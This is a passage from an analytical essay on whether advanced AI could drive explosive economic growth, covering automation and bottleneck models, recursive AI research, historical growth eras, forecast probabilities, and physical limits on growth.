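| Year | Tasks automated | Output (start = 1) | Average growth over the previous decade (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
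| 10 | 10% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 30% | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 50% | 4 | 3.7 |
| 70 | 70% | 11 | 5.9 |
| 80 | 80% | 25 | 8.4 |
| 90 | 90% | 100 | 15 |

Over the next five years, growth averages 32%. Automation never speeds up in this example, but each newly automated task raises output more than the last because people can concentrate on the fewer tasks that remain. Bottlenecks therefore delay most of the gain but don't remove it, provided that automation continues until nearly all tasks are automated. If it stopped permanently at 70%, growth from this source would never reach 7%.

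In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. He calls the slow tasks "weak links". For example, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. He thinks growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these tasks.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) fit such a model to American history in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* and find that capital has improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour at the same tasks. Automation raises growth mainly by moving work from people to machines, which improve faster. Automation accounts for around half of past growth, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by the two economists.

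Their forecasts vary widely with the scenario. In one, cited by Coey (2026) in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, output is 4% higher by 2040 and an acceleration might become detectable only after 2100. In the fastest, according to Bayesian Investor (2026), growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. The blogger himself expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner. The two economists still label their paper preliminary. Their model describes precisely how weak links slow growth, but how soon machines will take over those links is an assumption about AI that economic history can't supply.

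Automation could stop just short of complete because people prefer to get some services from other people. Chess programs beat every human player, yet audiences still pay to watch human tournaments. Davidson replies that if people wanted humans for only part of the economy, output elsewhere could grow very quickly for years before the human part came to dominate spending. In a pessimistic case considered by Erdil and Besiroglu, a quarter of tasks must stay human and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is only one-third, but output still rises eightfold. That is growth of about 30% a year if the rise takes eight years, but only 7% if it takes thirty.

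William Nordhaus devised seven tests for early signs of acceleration in American data up to about 2014. They used measures such as productivity growth, wages, the price of capital and capital's share of income. If machines were becoming good substitutes for workers, capital's share should rise. Davidson reports that five tests pointed away from explosive growth and two pointed towards it, but at a pace so slow that it would arrive around 2100. The results persuaded Davidson that explosive growth before 2040 was less likely, but hardly changed his view of the second half of the century.

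### Factories, laws and statistics

Even complete automation would not help much if people couldn't expand production quickly. Benjamin Jones notes that self-driving cars remove the driver but don't get passengers across town any faster, and that too many of them would create traffic jams. Doubling productivity every two and a half years would mean replacing vehicles, power plants and buildings long before they wear out. Research has physical delays too. If testing an AI system's theory required a larger particle collider, someone would have to build it first.

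Davidson answers that AI could raise incomes a great deal with little new infrastructure. Advice from excellent doctors, lawyers, engineers and teachers could become available everywhere, and AI could guide less skilled workers through practical jobs. He adds that some people already consume more than $1 million a year, about 100 times average world income, so average income could rise a great deal without new kinds of goods.

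Jones doubts this would be enough. Services that become abundant also become cheap, so they soon count for little in GDP. Most countries already fail to adopt the best available technology, often because of corruption, insecure property or conflict, and he sees no argument that AI would solve those problems. He finds 30% growth more plausible for a limited period, such as a decade, than for a century.

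The hardest physical limits appear to be some distance away. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching Earth, and that built-up land could grow almost a hundredfold. Even without greater efficiency, these limits would allow explosive growth of 30% a year for about eighteen years, which would raise output about a hundredfold. But people might not be able to build that fast. China has sustained growth of about 10% a year, and 30% would require construction and manufacturing to expand three times as fast. They also estimate that all the computers in the world in 2023 could have run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers, so expanding the AI workforce beyond that would have required new chip factories too.

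Law and politics could cause longer delays. Doctors and lawyers might resist competition from machines, and governments might require human supervision. Safety concerns are another reason to restrict AI, and might justify slower growth. Erdil and Besiroglu think a worldwide restriction would be hard to maintain because of the rewards for breaking it. They compare it with Britain's attempts to stop industrial machinery and skilled workers from leaving the country. Smugglers took machines and plans abroad from the 1780s, and Britain had dropped the bans by the 1840s.

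That comparison concerns the spread of a technology already in use, so it is weaker evidence about restrictions on developing one. Davidson similarly argues that a single permissive region could grow until it dominated world output. The region would need chips, energy and raw materials, and it might have to buy much of this from countries with stricter rules.

GDP might also fail to record a real acceleration. Statisticians can be slow to include new products, and they largely miss free ones. This error has been small so far: Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free digital content would have raised American growth by only 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014. Falling prices create a larger gap between GDP and physical change. If computer production or military power grew explosively while most spending went to services that only people provide, measured growth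 would be modest, without any error in measurement, even though the world was changing very quickly.

### Fast growth without a singularity

Ord shows that growth can keep speeding up forever without reaching infinity on any date. This matters because the equations that predict acceleration also predict infinity, which makes the whole argument look suspect. One way to avoid infinity is for the growth rate to rise with the logarithm of A, which increases very slowly, instead of with a power of A.

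Delays matter more than the choice of formula. Roodman noted that his equation leaves them out, but in AI research each new system must go through design, training and deployment before it can contribute to its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it is always a year, only ten improvements can happen in ten years, and ten finite improvements add up to a finite total even if each is far larger than the last.

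A singularity therefore requires infinitely many loops in a finite time, so the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough to keep the total time finite. If successive loops take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit. If the first loop takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into two years, and even a fixed gain from each loop would produce a singularity.

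Suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last, the first takes twelve months to build, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Capability would become infinite after two years. Now suppose that no generation can take less than a month. Capability would double four times in the first 22.5 months and once a month after that. The growth rate would then stop rising, but capability would still increase about 4,000-fold a year.

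Ord thinks a minimum like this is likely because some steps will always take time. He sketches a path in which AI research first speeds up as machines replace people, then grows exponentially at machine speed, then levels off near some limit.

Reaching the 30% threshold doesn't require growth to keep accelerating. Davidson considers an economy that has automated every task and whose technology can't improve any further. If its machines produce output equal to their own value each year, people reinvest 40% of that output, and 10% of the machines wear out annually, the economy grows at a steady 30% a year.

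Ord's result also implies that an explosion would be harder to recognize in advance. Even monthly growth rates of 10%, 20% and then 30% would not show that a singularity was coming, because the outcome depends on how the loop behaves later. He recommends that governments consider requiring AI companies to report their generation times. His equations describe AI capability. The world economy also has slower loops, because people have to build power stations and chip factories as well as software.

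### AI research and economic growth in late 2026

AI already helps people build AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper from September 2026, distinguishes this from "self-sustaining acceleration", a term it reserves for progress that AI systems can keep speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing. Most technologies have some feedback, so a feedback loop is weak evidence that the loop can sustain itself. The paper also models a wider loop, in which higher output pays for more computing and data and may relieve the bottlenecks.

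The developers' own figures show rapid adoption. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a change from chatbots that supplied short pieces of code to agents that write and edit whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI system, now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the company released its coding agent in preview. Code output per person has risen eightfold.

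An increase in code output can overstate how much research has sped up. If programming took half of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast while everything else stayed the same, the whole job would go about 1.8 times as fast. The figures also come from a company that sells the product and chooses what to count.

OpenAI has published a measure of how much its researchers use AI. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, with most of the increase after July. The chart doesn't show how much research this spending produced.

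METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure AI's research output directly. It used a public contest in which people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and where 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. The Decoder reports METR's rough estimate that each further 1% improvement took people 16 hours, or about $2,500 of work. METR then had six AI models try to beat the March 2026 record with a budget of up to $10,000 each, enough to pay people for a gain of about 4%. The AI agents made only small contributions.

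*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) helps interpret such results by comparing an AI agent to a robot that can pick apples only from the low branches. The robot may gather a lot of fruit at first without helping anyone reach the top. An early burst of improvements can therefore exaggerate what agents will add later, and a heavily optimized program is an especially hard test because its easy gains are gone. These results also predate the newest models, so they are better evidence about the first half of 2026 than about the end of it.

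World output shows no sign of another jump in growth. The IMF forecasts 3.1% growth for 2026, which is within the normal range of recent decades. Heavy spending on data centres is supporting that growth, so people are already turning a noticeable amount of output into computing. World output figures do not show the other half of Davidson's loop, in which that computing raises output enough to pay for still faster investment.

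That absence is reason to doubt that explosive growth has begun, but it is weak evidence about the 2030s and later, because growth in the automation example above stays below 4% until machines do half of all tasks. Nordhaus's tests should detect an acceleration before it shows up in total output. Repeating them with data up to 2026 would show whether the signs he did not find have since appeared.

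## How much a few past transitions say about the next one

An outside view is a forecast based on similar past cases, while an inside view is based on the details of the present one. Someone renovating a kitchen could add up how long each job should take, or ask how long the neighbours' renovations took. The neighbours' experience is often the better guide, because plans leave out whatever goes wrong. Past cases are a weaker guide to world growth than to kitchen renovations, which are common and much alike. Growth has made only two or three large jumps, in societies that had little in common.

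### Choosing the cases

Two people can take an outside view of the same question and reach opposite conclusions. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. One blog commenter compared the belief in a coming "singularity" with past beliefs in the coming of a new world, and claimed that none of those had come true. Hanson compared the singularity itself with earlier changes of growth mode, which did happen. Yudkowsky calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis".

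The commenter's list measures how reliable prophets have been, so it has little bearing on a forecast based on economic data. Hanson's list has a different weakness because it contains only successes. By his own account, most inventions did little to change the growth rate. If AI is the candidate for the next jump, one could reasonably compare it with all major technologies, very few of which would count as jumps.

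Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that inside and outside views differ only in degree. He argued that outside views rely on surface features already known to be useful, while inside views rely on more theoretical features, and that the important question is how well grounded those features are. He added that he had never based his whole case on projecting the last three jumps. *Model combination and adjustment* recommends using several sets of comparison cases and saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view".

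A commenter on *Phase transitions and AGI* agrees that extrapolating past growth is a weak reason to expect a jump within a century, even if Hanson's eras are real, but thinks the history matters because it supports the theory that population and technology drive each other. That theory predicts a jump if AI can replace workers. Using a few cases to support a theory is better than just counting them. But the evidence for the theory is also weak before 1800, and Roodman wrote in a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may offer no more insight than verbal debate.

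### From a fifth faster to a hundred times faster

The size of the predicted jump depends heavily on which past cases are chosen. In Hanson's history, each era grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) use a far smaller jump in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*. They added AI to DICE, a standard model for weighing the damage from climate change against the cost of preventing it. Without AI, the model's growth in output per person falls to 1.8% a year by 2100. If AI affects growth as earlier information technology did, the rate is about 2.1%. If AI resembles an industrial revolution, growth reaches 4.1%, or about 2.3 times the rate without AI.

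The table shows how several possible jumps would change a world economy growing at 3% a year. Hanson compares doubling times, so the last row divides the current doubling time of 23 years by 100.

| The next jump resembles | Change in growth | New doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier information technology, in Ye and colleagues' model | 1.2 times | 20 years |
| The modern rise, measured in percentage points | plus 3 points | 12 years |
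| An industrial revolution, in Ye and colleagues' model | 2.3 times | 10 years |
| The modern rise, measured as a ratio from 0.3% to 3% | 10 times | 2.6 years |
| One of Hanson's eras | 100 times | 3 months |

Ye and colleagues describe growth of 4.1% as "explosive", although it is far below Davidson's threshold of 30%. They chose their two AI scenarios from studies that disagree widely, to serve as lower and upper bounds. The upper scenario adds 0.8°C to warming by 2100 if governments do little to cut emissions.

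Part of the gap between 2.3 and 100 comes from how many steps history is divided into. World output grew by about 0.07% a year between 5000 BCE and 1 CE and now grows by about 3%, roughly forty times as fast. Someone who treats that rise as one event will expect a much bigger jump next time than someone who splits it into separate revolutions, such as three equal steps that each raised growth about 3.4-fold. The comparison also depends on whether growth is measured in total output, as Hanson does, or output per person.

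The second and fourth rows come from a dispute over how to describe the same rise. Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, objects that ratios of growth rates are misleading. Growth that reaches 3% has risen tenfold if it started at 0.3%, a hundredfold if it started at 0.03%, and infinitely if it started at zero, but the increase is close to 3 percentage points in every case. Jones concludes that an increase of 3 points has happened before, but nothing like an increase of nearly 30 has.

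Davidson replies by imagining two economists in 1600. One argues that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.03% to 0.3%, so it could rise tenfold again. The other answers that history has shown an increase of only about 0.3 percentage points and that 3% growth would be absurdly fast. The first economist would have been right, since growth later rose to about 3%. To keep the ratio of new to old growth rates from becoming infinite, Davidson also suggests using only rates that lasted for several doublings of output.

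That rule doesn't give a ratio of ten, however. In Roodman's series, growth averaged about 0.3% between 1500 and 1820, but output went through only about one and a half doublings. The slower growth between 5000 BCE and 1 CE lasted more than five doublings, and using it gives a ratio of about forty. Davidson's rule therefore excludes infinite jumps but permits very large ones. His story about 1600 is a good reply to anyone who rules out 30% growth because it has never happened, but it gives no reason to expect 30% in particular.

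Three past cases would leave a lot of uncertainty about the next speed-up even if everyone agreed on them. Suppose the next one is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth in size among the four. It then has a 50% chance of falling outside the range of the first three. With only two past cases, the chance is about 67%. The speed-ups that came with farming and with industry are fairly close in size in Hanson's preferred fit, but this is weak support for a narrower range, because his other fit to the same history gives speed-ups between 4 and 270.

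### When would the present era end?

Hanson estimates that world output grew a few hundredfold in each past era. If it grows as much in the present era, we can calculate when the era will end, but the answer depends on when we decide it began.

In Roodman's series, world output was $0.74 trillion in 1820, and it was about $2 trillion in 1900. If it has grown by 3% a year since 2019, it is now about $90 trillion in the same 1990 dollars. That is about 120 times the level of 1820 and 45 times the level of 1900. The time remaining at 3% growth is

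Years remaining = ln(final multiple / multiple so far) / ln(1.03)

If the current era began in 1820 and ends once output has grown 300-fold, it has about 31 years left. Output has already grown 120-fold, so it has to rise by another factor of 2.5. Measured in doublings, the era is 84% complete. If it began in 1900 instead, it is 67% complete and has about 64 years left.

| Start of the era | Growth so far | Ends after 200-fold growth | Ends after 300-fold growth | Ends after 500-fold growth |
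|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 230-fold | 2022 | 2035 | 2053 |
| 1820 | 120-fold | 2043 | 2057 | 2074 |
| 1900 | 45-fold | 2076 | 2090 | 2107 |

Moving the start from 1820 to 1900 makes every date about 34 years later, and moving it to 1700 makes them about 21 years earlier. If the economy grows 2% a year, an era that began in 1900 reaches 300-fold growth in 2122 instead of 2090.

None of these starting dates is clearly wrong. Growth was already rising in the eighteenth century, rising output per person began to contribute about as much to growth as rising population after 1820, and growth first reached about 3% in the twentieth century. It is also unclear why an era should end after a particular amount of growth. In Hanson's preferred fit, the economy grew about 480-fold during the hunting era and about 190-fold during the farming era.

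Hanson's own early forecasts varied just as much. In June 1998, he made two estimates four days apart, one of about a century and a half and one of about 50 years.

### A chance with every doubling

Another approach is to count how often growth has sped up as output grew. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Paul Christiano lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0, using figures from De Long. The doublings took 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20 years, and the latest had already lasted more than 20 when he wrote. Of the nine doublings after the first, six were shorter than the one before, but the last two were longer.

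Christiano's rule of thumb is that each doubling of output carries some chance of acceleration. He concludes that another acceleration may or may not be coming. The rule is more useful than that conclusion suggests, because it ties the chance of acceleration to how much the economy grows, and we can calculate what it implies.

At 3% a year, output will double about three times by 2100. If each doubling carries a 10% chance of acceleration, the chance of at least one by then is 28%. At 20% per doubling, it is 51%. Slower growth lowers these chances. If growth averages only 2%, output will double about twice, and the chance at 20% per doubling falls from 51% to 38%.

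The answer again depends on what counts as a jump. The world economy has doubled about sixteen times since 10,000 BCE, and growth has risen greatly twice in that time, with farming and with industry. That suggests a 13% chance of another large rise per doubling, or about 35% by 2100. Counting every doubling in Christiano's list that took less time than the one before gives a two-thirds chance per doubling and near certainty by 2100, but most of those accelerations were much smaller than the full rise in growth that came with industry.

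Davidson built a more careful version, which he calls the growth multiplier model. He divides history into periods in which output grew 1.6-fold and measures how the growth rate changed from each period to the next. To project the future, the model multiplies the present growth rate by one of those past changes, chosen at random, and repeats. On average, the growth rate has risen by about 40% each time output has doubled.

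If growth starts at 3% a year and rises by 40% each time output doubles, the first doubling takes 23 years and the next six take 17, 12, 9, 6, 5 and 3 years. Growth passes 30% after about 75 years, but it is only 4.2% after the first 23.

Davidson's model with random changes gives a median date of 2093 for growth above 30%, with a 10% chance that it comes by 2036 and a 15% chance that it never does. Roodman's model gives a median of 2043 because it treats recent slow growth as bad luck and predicts a quick return to the old trend. Davidson's model treats the current rate as the new normal. Davidson thinks the truth is somewhere between these two assumptions.

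The model's median date also depends on old data. The table shows how many years later it falls when Davidson gives less weight to distant observations. He prefers the weights in the second row.

| Weight of 1820 (2000 = 100%) | Weight of 3000 BCE | Delay in the median date (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 74% | 49% | 4 |
| 53% | 23% | 10 |
| 38% | 10% | 21 |
| 26% | 4% | 46 |
| 12% | 0.6% | 89 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 190 |

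Davidson considers the last three rows unreasonable because they rely almost entirely on the past 50 years to forecast a much longer period. Someone who thinks the demographic transition changed how growth works would disagree, because the earlier data would then come from a different kind of economy.

### The argument from ignorance

Davidson also offers an argument that doesn't require a theory of growth. Economists don't fully understand why growth rose so much in the past, or why it has been steady in the leading economies since about 1900, so it would be overconfident to rule out another rise. People in 1600 could not have imagined the industrial processes that later raised growth, so our being unable to imagine the next cause is weak evidence that there won't be one.

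This argument is a reason not to be certain, but it doesn't give a probability. Davidson estimates at least a 10% chance of explosive growth this century by multiplying two judgements. He puts the chance that sufficiently advanced AI will arrive in time at more than 30%, and the chance that it would then lead to explosive growth at more than one in three.

In an appendix he works out a higher figure:

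1. He puts the chance of AI that can do any job a person can do remotely at about 45% by 2080.
2. If it arrives, he gives an 80% chance that such AI tends to produce explosive growth, and a 75% chance that no unexpected bottleneck prevents it. Together these make 60%.
3. Multiplying 45% by 60% gives 27%.
4. If such AI does not arrive, he puts the chance of explosive growth at 2%, which adds about one percentage point.

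He rounds the total to 30%, and says he might have chosen anything from 15% to 60% on another day. He also gives about a 40% chance that growth in output per person will stay below 1.5% a year, which makes slow growth the most likely of his four outcomes.

Almost all of Davidson's 30% probability of explosive growth therefore depends on AI. He puts the probability of explosive growth without AI at 2%, though he allows that 5% to 10% could also be reasonable. A reader who accepts the argument from ignorance but doubts that machines will replace workers should be much closer to 2% than to 30%.

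Benjamin Jones calls 30% growth "very unlikely", partly because incomes would become about 1,000 times higher if it lasted 25 years (about 700 times at exactly 30%). American income per person today is about 100 times what people need to avoid starvation, so the world would need to make ten times the gains that took Americans from bare survival to their present wealth, all in a single generation. This is a strong objection to decades of such growth, but a weaker one to the ten years Davidson's definition requires, when incomes would rise about 14-fold.

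Another reviewer objected to where Davidson puts the burden of proof, giving the example of a daughter who tripled in weight in her first year. At that rate she would have weighed 2.7 billion pounds at 18. The reviewer's point was that biology explains why children stop growing, so it is a far better guide than the trend. The comparison is fair as a warning, but economists have no comparable knowledge of when growth should stop, because doctors have watched billions of children grow up and nobody has watched another world economy mature.

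The same reviewer put the chance of explosive growth in output at close to zero, and in productivity at perhaps 20%. People whose wages doubled every few years might work much less or retire at 35, which would make output grow more slowly than productivity. Davidson answered that this matters less if machines do most of the work. Anton Korinek was more sympathetic in *Comments on GWP Growth*, but called any answers to such questions "necessarily tentative, speculative and uncertain".

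### What economists forecast

Economists' long-range forecasts are much closer to the conventional expectation. Davidson relies on a 2018 survey by Christensen, in which experts' average forecast for growth in world output per person to 2100 was 2.1% a year, with a 10th to 90th percentile range of 0.6% to 3.5%. No expert gave average growth above 6% more than a 10% chance.

The survey predates today's AI systems, so it is a poor guide to what economists would answer now. The organizers also steered the choice of comparison cases by giving participants growth rates for 1900 to 2000 but nothing about earlier centuries or ways growth might accelerate. They did not ask about outcomes with less than a 10% chance. Participants rated their own expertise on the question at only about 6 out of 10.

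Statistical forecasts have a similar limitation. Davidson describes two models that estimate a constant long-run growth rate from data since 1900 and let growth vary around it. In both, explosive growth is more than 25 standard deviations from the average, which makes it practically impossible. But that result follows from assuming a constant rate, and the same assumption would have ruled out the industrial revolution.

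More recent work also points to slow growth. Jones and colleagues found in 2026 that professional forecasts of productivity fit additive growth, in which productivity rises by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth rate declines. On that pattern, American productivity growth would fall from 0.9% in 2020 to about 0.7% in 2050. Ye and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI resembles earlier information technology and world output per person grows by about 2.1% a year from mid-century onwards. That is close to the 2018 average, even though the scenario includes a contribution from AI.

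### Limits on size and limits on speed

Holden Karnofsky has calculated how long ordinary growth could continue before the economy became implausibly large. At 2% a year, the economy would be 10^70 times its present size in about 8,100 years. Our galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support more output than the whole world economy produces today. At 3% a year, the economy would reach that size in about 5,500 years.

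Energy sets a much earlier limit. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) compares the world's energy use, 633 exajoules a year, with the sunlight that reaches Earth and with the Sun's whole output. The table uses the paper's figures, adds Karnofsky's limit, and assumes that energy use grows as fast as the economy.

| Limit | Possible growth from today | Years at 2% | Years at 3% | Years at 30% |
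|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 8,600-fold | 460 | 310 | 35 |
| The Sun's whole output | 19 trillion-fold | 1,500 | 1,000 | 120 |
| One present world economy per atom in the galaxy | 10^70-fold | 8,100 | 5,500 | 610 |

Nuclear fusion would not remove the limit on Earth, because all the energy people use eventually becomes heat. If energy use from sources other than sunlight grew 3% a year, the heat would raise the planet's surface to the boiling point of water in a little over 300 years and make it unbearable well before that.

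Energy use grew by 2.1% a year between 1964 and 2024, more slowly than output, so economic growth could last longer than the table implies. Nachtrieb and Smith worry about the opposite case, in which AI raises the growth of electricity demand from 3% to 15% a year. If all energy use grew that fast, it would take about 60 years to match the sunlight reaching Earth. But AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, so this case requires AI's electricity use to keep growing just as fast after it has become most of the total.

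These calculations show that 3% growth can't continue forever, although it feels normal to people who have never known anything else. They are of very little use for predicting the next century, because at 3% a year the world economy will be about nine times its present size in 2100, far below any limit in the table. Growth has to slow at some point in the next few thousand years, but it could speed up first.

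All the limits in the table apply to the level of output, or how large the economy can become, rather than to how quickly it can grow. Bacteria in ideal conditions can double every ten minutes, so living systems can grow far faster than 30% a year. The time a cell needs to divide limits the bacteria's growth rate, but they soon fill the dish, whose size limits their number.

The time people need to build a power station, finish a medical trial or train for a new job limits how fast an economy can grow. Sunlight and land limit how large it can get. A limit on size determines how long fast growth can last, but it doesn't stop fast growth from starting. Differences between estimates of that limit also matter less when growth is fast. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could increase about a thousandfold, which is less than an eighth of Nachtrieb and Smith's figure. At 30% growth a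 year, the higher figure would allow only eight more years of growth.

People might also run out of things they want. One reviewer of Davidson's report took $4 billion a year as a rough upper limit on what one person could consume. Average income would reach that amount in about 46 years at 30% growth, and in about 600 years at 2%. A limit near this level would matter only after decades of explosive growth.

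### What the next twenty years could show

The three views lead to different predictions for the next two decades. The table's figures for continuous acceleration assume growth of 3% today and a scale effect of 0.55, which is Roodman's estimate, so growth after t years is 3% / (1 − 0.55 × 0.03 × t).

| What to watch | Separate eras | Continuous acceleration | Single transition |
|---|---|---|---|
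| World growth | About 3%, unless a new era begins | About 3.6% in 2036 and 4.5% in 2046 | A slow decline towards 2.5% or less |
| Output per person in the leading economies | About 1.7% growth until the new sector is large | Growth rising clearly above 1.7% | Growth of 1.7% or lower |
| Fast-growing sectors | One keeps its pace as it becomes a large part of the economy | Many industries speed up together | They slow down, or their share of spending falls |

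The view that growth accelerates continuously is the easiest to prove wrong. If it were right, world output in 2046 would be about twice today's level, compared with about 1.7 times if growth declined gradually from 3% to 2.5%. Another twenty years without acceleration would be strong evidence against the simple version of this view.

Davidson's version could still be true, because it predicts acceleration only if machines can replace most workers. Testing it would require AI that can do nearly all work more cheaply than people, and firms that are free to use it. If world growth then stayed near 3% for many years, either his theory would be wrong or bottlenecks would be much stronger than he thinks.

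Some signs should appear before world growth changes. Davidson notes that manufacturing grew much faster than the rest of the economy before the industrial revolution noticeably affected total output. A LessWrong post about Davidson's report suggests watching for new companies that grow rapidly just by adding computing power. This would suggest that extra computers no longer need extra people to be useful. It would be more informative than heavy spending on data centres, which could also come from investors who overestimate future profits.

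The view that growth rose in a single transition would be hard to defend if the leading economies grew by 4% or more per person a year for a decade, without a war or deep recession to recover from. Slower growth would fit that view well, but it would also fit the theory that falling birth rates have interrupted a longer acceleration.

The theory of separate eras is the hardest to refute by waiting, because it predicts long periods without a jump. Suppose it implies a 20% chance of a jump within twenty years, the single-transition view implies 1%, and someone considers the two equally likely. Twenty years without a jump should lower that person's confidence in separate eras only from 50% to 45%, while a jump in that time should raise it to 95%.
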